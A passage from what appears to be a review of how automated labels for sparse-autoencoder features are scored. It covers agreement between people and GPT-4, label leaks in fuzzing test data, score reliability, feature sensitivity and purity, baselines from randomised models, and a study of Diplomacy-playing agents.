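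The table comparing GPT-4's categories with the human ones, for one layer of GPT-2 XL, gives a less favourable result. People kept 82% of the semantic labels, and the average agreement across all five categories is 78.6%. With equal numbers of features in each of GPT-4's categories, chance agreement is 20%, so kappa is (0.786 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.73. That is still substantial agreement, and it is the safer figure for how well GPT-4 agrees with people.

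When Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus categorise 200 of the features, its kappa with GPT-4 was 0.84. As with intruder detection, the two models' answers seem to match each other more closely than they match people's, so a second model can't fully replace a human check. Much of the disagreement between people and GPT-4 was about which features belonged in "other", the category for features with no consistent pattern. People moved 14% of GPT-4's "prediction" features and 9% of its "semantic" features into "other". They also found a pattern in 38% of the features GPT-4 had put in "other".

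### Sixteen people and two image features

A scorer uses a label to predict activations. Neither of these studies had people do this, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) did for image features, using a version of the simulation score.

Participants saw five bird photographs that strongly activated a feature. Each photograph was divided into 16 squares, and a number from 0 to 2 on each square showed how strongly the feature fired there. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted the numbers for ten more photographs. A Gemma model did the same task using only written captions of the squares.

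The study covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, and took people 25 minutes on average. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. Gemma's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people's correlated at 0.51 and 0.63. Most people named the right concept, so their lower scores came mainly from predicting the activations less accurately. In the "so far" example, by contrast, a person wrote a reasonable label and a language model failed to apply it.

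Chiaburu and colleagues also checked whether Gemma and people did well on the same photographs. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. They take this as evidence that their automated score captures how people perceive the quality of explanations, but the evidence is weak because the correlation is across 14 photographs, not across features. It suggests that some photographs are harder than others for both Gemma and people. To show that a high score identifies features people find clear, the study would have needed to test many features, including some confusing ones.

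For their second finding, they used more data. They trained SAEs on all 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image models and three datasets, and calculated seven common measures for each. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and two of those three had the opposite sign from what theory predicts.

Two of the measures, the adapted simulation score and the monosemanticity score, are meant to capture interpretability directly. The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The configuration with the best simulation score (0.43) had one of the worst monosemanticity scores (0.001), and the one with the best monosemanticity score (0.106) had a simulation score of only 0.16. The monosemanticity score's developers had also tested it on people, but with SAEs trained on whole images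 rather than parts of images. So agreement with people in one study doesn't show that a different measure is valid, or that the same measure is valid in a different setting.

### Why the strongest examples are not enough

Researchers usually show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether its label fits. Suppose the ten images with the highest activation all show huskies. Raters will agree that "huskies" fits, but "dogs" and "animals" also fit all ten. Raters can't tell from these images that most dogs don't activate the feature, or that its weaker activations are mostly on snow.

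Such ratings measure a kind of recall, in the sense used for detection scores, and only for the strongest activations. They don't measure precision, because the raters never see images that match the label but fail to activate the feature.

Bai and colleagues used this design to test their own labelling method, Describe-and-Dissect, in which a language model summarises captions of a neuron's top images. Crowd workers saw the top ten images for each of 1,000 neurons in two image classifiers, and rated four competing labels from 1 to 5. For ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, workers gave Describe-and-Dissect's labels an average rating of 4.15 and chose them as the best of the four 51% of the time. Labels from the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, which picks a concept from a fixed list, averaged 3.67 and were chosen 23% of the time.

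A later study by an overlapping group, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used the whole activation range and found almost no difference between these two methods on ResNet-50. Workers saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept, rather than giving an opinion about the label. The score is the correlation, over the whole dataset, between the neuron's activation on an image and the presence of the concept in it. This is close to a simulation score with people in place of the scorer.

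The obstacle is cost. Three workers judging each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single label. A small random sample doesn't solve this, because most concepts are rare and the sample may not include a single example. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore choose the images deliberately. The correlation is an average over all N images:

ρ = (1/N) × Σ aᵢcᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and cᵢ is the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images on which the product is large contribute most, so the method draws them more often, a technique called importance sampling. It gets a rough guess at cᵢ from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, and draws each image with a probability roughly proportional to the size of the guessed product. It then corrects for the uneven draw by giving likelier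 images less weight, so an image that was 30 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts one-thirtieth as much.

The other obstacle is that crowd workers make mistakes, at a rate of about 13% in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". If a concept appears in 10 images out of 1,000, a single worker who judged them all would correctly select about 9 of the 10 and wrongly select about 129 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues combine the answers using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability π that the concept is present. If both of two workers say yes, the probability becomes:

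P = 0.87²π / (0.87²π + 0.13²(1 − π))

With a prior of 1%, two yes votes raise the probability that the concept is present to only 31%. A third raises it to 75%.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried using SigLIP's estimate as the prior, which reduced the error further but made the result depend less on the workers' answers. If SigLIP gives a 99.9% probability that a concept is present and both workers say it is absent, the formula still gives a probability of 96%. Only the version with the fixed 1% prior measures what people think.

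The 2025 paper estimated savings of about 30-fold from choosing the images and 5-fold from combining the ratings. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026), lowers these estimates to 13-fold and 3-fold, or about 40-fold together. A large study is still affordable with these savings. The 2025 version evaluated 1,000 labels, from five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image models, for $720.

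The table shows its results with the fixed prior, next to a fully automated score in which SigLIP replaces the workers:

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.151 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
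| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.150 |

In the later study, Describe-and-Dissect's large lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank to 0.008 on ResNet-50, well within the margin of error, and CLIP-Dissect was ahead on the other model. The change of test may not be the only reason. The later study also ran Describe-and-Dissect with a different language model and looked only at the last block of ResNet-50, while Bai and colleagues had sampled four blocks. But Oikarinen and colleagues also suspect that language models given only the most strongly activating images write labels too specific to fit weaker activations. Linear Explanations, which ranked first, was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations.

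Its first-place result also calls for caution, because two of the study's authors invented it and it uses SigLIP to find labels, which gives it an advantage whenever SigLIP also helps with the scoring. With the fixed prior, it still comes first on both models, but its lead over the runner-up is only slightly larger than the margin of error.

Oikarinen and colleagues also conclude that the automated score is reliable, because it ranks the methods in the same order as people do. With the fixed prior, the two rankings match exactly for ViT-B-16. For ResNet-50, people rank Describe-and-Dissect second, but it comes fourth by SigLIP score. The automated score therefore seems good enough to find the best of several methods, but less dependable for close comparisons. All the correlations are also low. Even allowing for workers' mistakes, a label with a correlation of 0.18 can describe a neuron's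 top ten images well and still account for only a small part of its behaviour.

Studies of language models have found similar results. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL as claims that a neuron fires on all text about a concept and on no other text. By that standard, even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, but people still understand their strongest activations best. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, people were 78% accurate on the strongest activations and 65% accurate overall.

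Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five snippets activated the feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, Llama 3.1 70B could only guess which snippet was the weak one, and would be right 20% of the time. It picked the weak snippet 51% of the time.

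## What can a high automated score leave out?

A high detection or fuzzing score is good evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to sort the test items and the items included cases where a wrong or incomplete label would fail. Many test sets don't meet both conditions.

### Test items that give the answer away

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* used Neuronpedia's records of its fuzzing tests to measure how well a scorer could do without the label. The sample was 1,001 test runs on 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. Each run has twenty snippets on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't, and every snippet has some marked tokens.

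A simple rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark achieves a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models, which had the label.

The rule works because of how the code builds the snippets. For an activating snippet, the code takes 17 tokens around the token where the feature activates most strongly. That token is therefore the ninth in 91.3% of activating snippets, and the code nearly always marks it. A silent snippet has no activation to mark, so the code chooses which tokens to mark at random. But it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every silent snippet, almost never on the ninth token.

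The number of marks also helps distinguish silent snippets from activating ones. Silent snippets have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the paper rebuilt them from the code and inferred which version had run. If the marks in silent snippets actually fell at random, the ninth token would be marked about a fifth of the time (3.6 / 17). The first rule would then score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models (p = 0.16). This uncertainty doesn't affect the counting rule, which doesn't depend on where the marks are.

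Other test data have similar leaks:

| Test data | Rule that doesn't use the label | Rule's score | Language models with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (fuzzing) | Yes if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B (fuzzing) | Yes if the number of marks differs from that in silent snippets | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current delphi (fuzzing) | Yes if one particular position has no mark | 0.978 | not tested |
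| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons (simulation) | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma result comes from only 12 features. The scores in the last row are correlations, and the rule for that row relies on the order of OpenAI's files, which list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. GPT-4 had no access to that order, so it can't have used it. But the comparison shows that a scorer can get a respectable simulation score by distinguishing passages where the neuron is active from those where it isn't, without identifying which tokens matter.

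A leak does more harm if scorers exploit it, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer on only 16 of the items each language model judged. The models accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating snippets with no mark on the ninth token, and rejected all five non-activating snippets with a mark there. So they don't seem to follow that rule, but their accuracy was somewhat higher on features for which counting marks works well.

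A small network trained on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict activations scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without any labels scored 0.438, or 83% as high. On ordinary text, the version with labels scored only 0.193.

The leak may also inflate scores without changing which features score highest. In the paper's test, Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, had an average simulation score for 49 features of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. The snippets and passages also differed in length, which could account for some of the drop. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, so features that scored high on the snippets tended to score high on the random passages too.

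One proposed repair is to cut passages at random points. On passages cut this way, the best rule based on position scores only 0.015. Jev scores 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features, so most of the information it uses must come from the labels.

The repair for fuzzing is to give each silent snippet a pattern of marks copied from a random activating snippet for the same feature. The reasoning rests on an upper limit for any rule that looks only at the marks:

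balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks differ between activating and silent snippets. It is 1 if no pattern occurs in both, and 0 if every pattern is equally common in both. A rule that scores 0.979 implies a TV of at least 0.958. Copying the marks makes TV zero, so no such rule can beat guessing. The paper proves this but doesn't build or try the repaired test. In the meantime, it recommends publishing the best label-free rule's score next to the language model's.

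### How much of the score belongs to the feature?

A test without leaks still depends on one sample of text and one explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They scored about 250 features from an SAE for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and then repeated the scoring with one thing changed at a time. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

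ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score moves when the researchers change the set-up. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score. At 0, a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
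|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The random draw of activating snippets | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

*The first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.*

Paraphrasing a label should have little effect on its score. This holds for detection and simulation, but fuzzing scores change, which is partly why van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But when they drew new snippets from the same text, fuzzing scores were the most stable of the three, although none was reliable.

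Choosing features by score can be unreliable because the ranking depends on which text snippets are drawn. For simulation and detection, the top ten of 250 features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another by about 0.4 features or less, and a list of ten features picked at random would overlap by 0.4 on average. An SAE's average score doesn't reveal this problem, because increases and decreases in individual features' scores cancel out. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four very different collections of text.

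Some changes are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why the top ten also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections made up largely of web text.

The draw of snippets also affects comparisons between SAEs. On Pythia-160M, it accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. If a paper reports a slightly higher score for a new type of SAE using one draw from one collection, the difference may be due to chance.

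These figures make single scores look bad, but random error shrinks when researchers average several draws. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n scores, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging over ten draws would raise the reliability of detection from 0.18 to about 0.68 on Pythia-160M, and from 0.07 to about 0.43 on Apertus-8B. It wouldn't make simulation reliable, since its reliability across draws was about zero. A low ICC can also mean that the features in the sample are about equally easy to describe, which would make them hard to rank even with an accurate test.

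### Features that stay silent when the label fits

Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful requests", and an investigator sees that it does not fire on a conversation. Whether this is evidence that the conversation contains no harmful requests depends on the feature's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on new text that resembles its known examples.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured feature sensitivity without using labels, because a low score could otherwise have come from a bad label rather than an unreliable feature. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short snippets that activate a feature and asked for ten similar new texts. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", these might include a sorbet recipe and a sentence about a craving during pregnancy. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

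The test covered 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of the 1,347 with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Across all the features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred because GPT-4.1 mini had written unsuitable texts. They had people compare texts with a feature's known examples, without telling them where each text came from. The features all had high automated scores. People rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. So in most cases the text was suitable, but the feature failed to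 activate on it.

Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get more features. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Feature absorption may partly explain this. A general feature such as "maths" can stop firing on algebra once the SAE has a separate algebra feature, because training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time.

The true averages could be lower. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the text. This removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs and 51% in SAEs with 65,000 features, so the remaining features may be simpler than usual.

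Detection tests rarely reveal low sensitivity because they pick their silent passages at random. Suppose a feature labelled "month names" fires on only half of the passages that mention a month, and 2% of all passages mention one. Then about 1% of silent passages mention a month. A test with twenty silent passages has an 82% chance of including none of these, in which case a scorer using the label can get every item right even though the feature misses half of the passages that mention a month.

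The obvious fix is to use better counterexamples. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed taking them from passages that activate similar features, because random passages are a weak test of a label's precision. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. Tian and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem in early trials. When they added automated labels to GPT-4.1 mini's instructions, the texts it wrote became less likely to activate the feature.

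### Labels that cover one meaning of several

A label can also be too narrow. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the label mentions only Socrates, a test on random text will probably contain neither subject, so the scorer will correctly predict no activation and the label will look perfect. A test that adds top-activating examples could also miss the mistake if Socrates activates the feature more strongly than Los Angeles does.

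Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate such failures by giving each label four scores:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether passages that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does |
| Responsiveness | Whether real passages that express the labelled concept activate the feature more than those that don't |
| Purity | Whether the feature's strongest activations are all on the labelled concept |
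| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept |

One example is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt". Its label was only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages with strong activations did contain the word. Clarity was low because a language model given only the label "belt" writes about other belts, which don't activate the feature. An ordinary detection test might well miss this problem, since few random passages mention belts of any kind.

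Responsiveness and purity use the same passages but can give very different scores. Suppose we run the Socrates feature on 1,000 passages, including ten that mention Socrates and ten that mention Los Angeles. The Los Angeles passages activate the feature most strongly, followed by the Socrates passages. Each Socrates passage therefore activates it more strongly than 980 of the 990 passages that don't mention Socrates. Responsiveness rescales this share so that chance is zero, giving 2 × 980/990 − 1 = 0.98.

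Purity is the average precision. At each Socrates passage, going down the list, it takes the share of passages so far that mention Socrates, and then averages these shares:

purity = (1/11 + 2/12 + 3/13 + … + 10/20) / 10 ≈ 0.33

The label "Socrates" is right about ten passages and wrong about the ten on which the feature fires most.

Puri and colleagues then checked whether simulation scores reveal this problem. They took existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. Many of the labels had low purity despite high simulation scores. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score alone would therefore have favoured labels that miss some of a neuron's meanings.

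Wider SAEs were again harder to label. For Neuronpedia's labels, clarity fell from 0.43 with 16,000 features to 0.29 with 65,000, and purity fell from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suspect that narrower features need more exact labels than explainers usually write. But a feature with low sensitivity would get a low clarity score however good its label, so the features themselves may account for some of the fall.

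The four scores have their own source of error, the language model that judges whether each passage expresses the concept. GPT-4o mini, the usual judge, agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on 79% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept.

Zhang and Wang address the same problem with a ranking test. The scorer sees the label and three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and has to rank them by activation. Guessing would be right one time in six. In a trial on 80 artificial features, they paired each correct label with one that swapped the medium and strong triggers. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. It scored higher for 67 when the score was based on predicting activations in fixed intervals. With yes-or-no scores, it scored higher for at most 22, because both labels describe a feature that fires on the same passages.

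They then applied the test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. Features differ a lot in how much they contribute to an SAE's total activation, and the ten that fire most often typically account for 7.8% of it. Scorers ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute the most, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven types of SAE. Still, it means that an average over all features slightly overstates how accurate the labels are for the features a researcher will meet most often.

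A better label format might help with features that have several meanings. Ma and colleagues propose labels with separate components and an explainer that repeatedly revises its label in a branching search. They report that both improve the labels.

Even a label with a single, clear meaning can be wrong. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a 2026 paper from an overlapping group, SAE features that seem to represent reasoning may respond to simpler cues that often occur alongside it. The group took reasoning text that strongly activated a feature and looked for versions that didn't activate it. If removing the cue stops the feature from activating while the reasoning remains, "reasoning" is a poor label, although it would score well on ordinary text, where the cue and the reasoning usually appear together.

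### What happens when the feature fires

All the tests so far, apart from faithfulness, concern what makes a feature fire, but people often read a label as a claim about the feature's role in the model as well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested that claim, by intervening on neurons in GPT-2 XL to see whether they carried the concept in GPT-4's label through to the model's output. Even the labels with the highest confidence had "little to no causal efficacy".

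These were raw neurons from an old model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features. But a case from Zhang and Wang shows that accurate input-side labels can mislead readers about SAE features too. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fire together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts had much the same effect, although a reader would expect the features to do different jobs. Both raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word, by an average of 0.56 and 0.61.

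Paulo and colleagues included an intervention score among their five scoring methods. It measures whether someone can make sense of a feature's effects on the output, and they found that it accounts for some features the other scores miss. Puri and colleagues note that input-side and output-side scores often correlate, but a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

### High scores for untrained models

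A label may also be accurate without describing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The copies couldn't predict text. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE, and compared the fuzzing scores.

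For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random noise in place of every token, and the scores fell to near chance. The fuzzing test can therefore detect features with no pattern, even though it didn't distinguish the trained model from the random one. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits earlier work on one-layer models in which automated scores did separate the two.

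The likely reason is that a random network still turns each word into a consistent set of numbers. An SAE can learn a feature that fires on one word, such as "lizard", and the label "the word 'lizard'" would then be correct and score highly. Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it was generally lower and didn't increase.

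A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found meaningful features in a trained model. The model may still have such features, and their labels may still be true. Researchers could report the score for a randomised copy of the model as a baseline, along with some measure of how abstract the features are.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with SAEs themselves. In its tests, random baselines were competitive with fully trained SAEs on four common evaluation metrics.

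If such metrics are poor measures of what an SAE has learned, one alternative is to test SAEs on practical tasks. SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, combines eight measures, including reconstruction, automated label scores, and tasks such as detecting a given concept or making a model forget a subject. Its developers concluded that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better results in practice. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features first and add finer ones, did slightly worse than other types on the usual proxies but were much better at separating concepts.

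The proxies in that comparison are mainly reconstruction and sparsity, so it is weaker evidence about label scores. It also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a feature with a high-scoring label is more useful than another feature in the same SAE with a low-scoring label. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench's tasks, but Tian and colleagues found that these SAEs' features, like those of other types, become less sensitive as the SAE gets wider.

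### What the scores are still good for

These results don't show that automated scores are meaningless. When the labels were shuffled, Jev's score fell almost to zero, and the score of an open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Scores also rank explainers in a believable order when everything else is held fixed. In Puri and colleagues' tests, average purity was 0.35 for labels by Llama 3.2 1B, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for GPT-4o.

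Choosing between two labels for the same feature is harder. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compared 105 labels for 49 features on both of its sets of passages. The same label came first on both sets for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But the best label differed between two halves of a single set nearly as often as it did between the two sets, so ten passages per feature are too few to choose between labels with similar scores.

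Longer tests and averaging would reduce this kind of noise. Several other faults also have known remedies, such as random cuts, close counterexamples and checks on randomised models. These remedies don't make the scorer better at applying labels, and its difficulty with that probably contributed to the experts' low scores in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison. Even with these remedies, the test still measures when a feature fires rather than what it does.

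Cost is not much of an obstacle. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, running detection on ten separate draws of snippets for 100,000 features would cost about $5,900, and writing new labels for each draw would add about $200.

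## Do labels help a reader predict what a model will do?

People can often use a label to predict when a feature will fire. In a small test from *SAEExplainer*, three annotators each read labels for 50 features. For each feature, they saw two texts with similar meanings and picked the one they thought activated it. Only one did. With labels from the paper's own method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features (87%), while guessing would give 50%. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, three annotators did the explainer's and scorer's work by hand for 30 features. Their activation predictions matched GPT-5 mini's 97.3% of the time, but the scores calculated from those predictions had a correlation of only 0.74.

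Predicting what the model will do is harder because the reader has to know how a feature affects the output, and many other features are active at the same time. Experiments that test this with people tend to be small, and some researchers avoid them. Kim and colleagues, for example, chose case studies with three experts over a controlled user study because the field is young and the task needs a lot of expertise. Their experts diagnosed faults in the labelling process and didn't have to predict the model's behaviour.

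### Diplomacy agents, early and late in training

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B to play it by rewarding good play. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour over 25 rounds of training.

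They ran 900 game records through an SAE and picked out features whose activity rose or fell during training. A feature's label and its direction of change together form a hypothesis, such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums". They also had a language model group similar features and write one hypothesis for each group. For comparison, they produced hypotheses without features by having Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the games and Claude Opus 4.5 look for trends in the summaries.

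The SAE was built for Gemma 3 27B, but a Qwen model played the games, so the SAE's features had no part in producing the behaviour. The study therefore tests whether feature labels usefully describe text, not whether they explain the model that the features come from.

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. For each hypothesis, they answered yes or no to whether it helped them understand the training and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. Language models then tested whether the hypotheses improved predictions.

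| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: easy to apply | Improved the language models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries of the games | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

Experts gave the highest ratings to the hypotheses that helped the language models least. This is another reason not to use ratings in place of a test of prediction.

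In the test with language models as judges, each model saw two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five rounds of training and one from the last five, and had to say which came later. Each model judged both with and without the hypothesis. Yan and colleagues pooled the answers of three models and counted a hypothesis as helpful if accuracy rose and McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.05.

The counts for single features and summaries are hard to check. The paper lists three single-feature examples and six summary examples, and none of the nine has a p-value below 0.05. One has an uplift of 26.7 points and a p-value of 0.65, which is impossible with the stated 50 pairs and three judges. Either some hypotheses had far fewer pairs or the p-values include a correction that the paper doesn't describe.

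The choice of excerpts is a bigger problem. For the hypothesis that agents increasingly talk like Napoleon, the late excerpt came from a passage where the Napoleon features fired, while the early one came from a random place. A judge who has read the hypothesis will correctly pick the excerpt with Napoleon in it, and would do so even if the agents had talked like Napoleon just as often at the start. A large uplift therefore shows mainly that the judge can recognise the behaviour described in the label, much as a detection score does.

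Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both excerpts at random, and the average uplift for features was 7 points instead of 8. Selecting the excerpts therefore seems to have had little effect on that average, but the uplifts of 34 to 53 points for the grouped hypotheses they list as examples were measured with selected excerpts. They also note that the three judges agreed far more once they had a hypothesis (kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.61), and take this as a sign that the hypothesis carries real information. But judges given the same advice about what to look for will agree more even if the advice is wrong.

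### Thirty-two people and 18 hypotheses

Yan and colleagues then gave the same task to 32 volunteers, using 12 hypotheses from groups of features and six from summaries. Each person judged five pairs of excerpts without a hypothesis, then the same five pairs with one. Yan and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested with people whether SAE features help on a downstream task.

| From groups of SAE features | Uplift (points) | From summaries | Uplift (points) |
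|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to territory ("my", "your") | +52 | Focus on attacking Germany | +41 |
| Imperial roleplay | +35 | Aggressive diplomacy | −15 |
| Ultimatums | +32 | Deceptive diplomacy | −23 |
| Coalitions against a shared enemy | +27 | Risk tolerance | −26 |
| Analysis of other players' incentives | +23 | Early elimination (decreasing) | −28 |
| Assertions of military strength | +15 | Trouble submitting orders (decreasing) | −48 |
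| Reflection on its own manipulation | +12 | | |
| Offers of explicit exchanges | −2 | | |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | −15 | | |
| Corrupted text | −19 | | |
| Tool errors (decreasing) | −23 | | |
| Foreign languages | −28 | | |

The paper's abstract says that even SAE features that seem helpful "may be worse than useless to humans", while the caption to the results says that a majority of them improved accuracy. Both statements fit the table, where seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses improved accuracy and five reduced it. The average uplift was about 9 points for the SAE hypotheses, −17 for those from summaries, and less than one point across all 18.

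Even the SAE average may overstate how well feature labels do in general, because Yan and colleagues say they tested selected top features. The comparison with summaries is also uneven. Hypotheses from summaries tend to describe strategy over a whole game, which can run to 50,000 tokens, and a 250-token excerpt shows little of that strategy.

The results for individual hypotheses rest on very few answers. The study collected 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis. These must include answers given without a hypothesis, because 32 people who each answered five questions with one can have given at most 160 answers. There were therefore perhaps seven or eight answers per hypothesis in each condition. The reported accuracies are consistent with this, since eight right answers out of nine would give 0.89 and five out of seven would give 0.71.

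With eight answers, coin-flipping would give an accuracy between 25% and 75% about 93% of the time. Chance would put only one or two of the 18 hypotheses outside this range, but eight are, so the differences probably aren't all noise. They could still come from the choice of excerpts, because each hypothesis had only five pairs. The matched design should have helped, because it allows people's accuracy to be compared on the same pairs with and without the hypothesis. But every uplift in the table is the accuracy with the hypothesis minus one overall baseline of 48%, so it doesn't account for how difficult that hypothesis's pairs were.

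A useless hypothesis should leave people guessing, with an accuracy near 50%, so the negative results need some explanation. Nobody answered correctly for the hypothesis about trouble submitting orders. It was one of three hypotheses about a behaviour becoming less common, and all three did badly. For example, if tool errors decrease during training, the reader should pick the excerpt without errors as the later one, but some people may have picked the one with errors. If so, the problem was how the question combined with the hypothesis, not the description of the behaviour.

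The foreign-language hypothesis failed for another reason. Yan and colleagues found that several of its pairs contained no foreign-language text. This is odd, because they had meant to centre excerpts on strong activations. Either the sampling didn't work as described, or the features also fire on ordinary English and the label is wrong. The language-model judges gained 34 points from a very similar hypothesis, so their results would have poorly predicted how people did with this one.

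### Using the hypotheses as advice

If the hypotheses describe behaviour that wins games, they might also improve an untrained player. Yan and colleagues added ten of them, each with three example messages, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score was 43.65 ± 8.06, which is 14% higher than the 38.20 ± 2.24 it scored with its ordinary instructions.

They report a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006, which don't match the number of games they describe. If the figures after ± are standard deviations and each condition had n games, then:

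t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/n + 2.24²/n)

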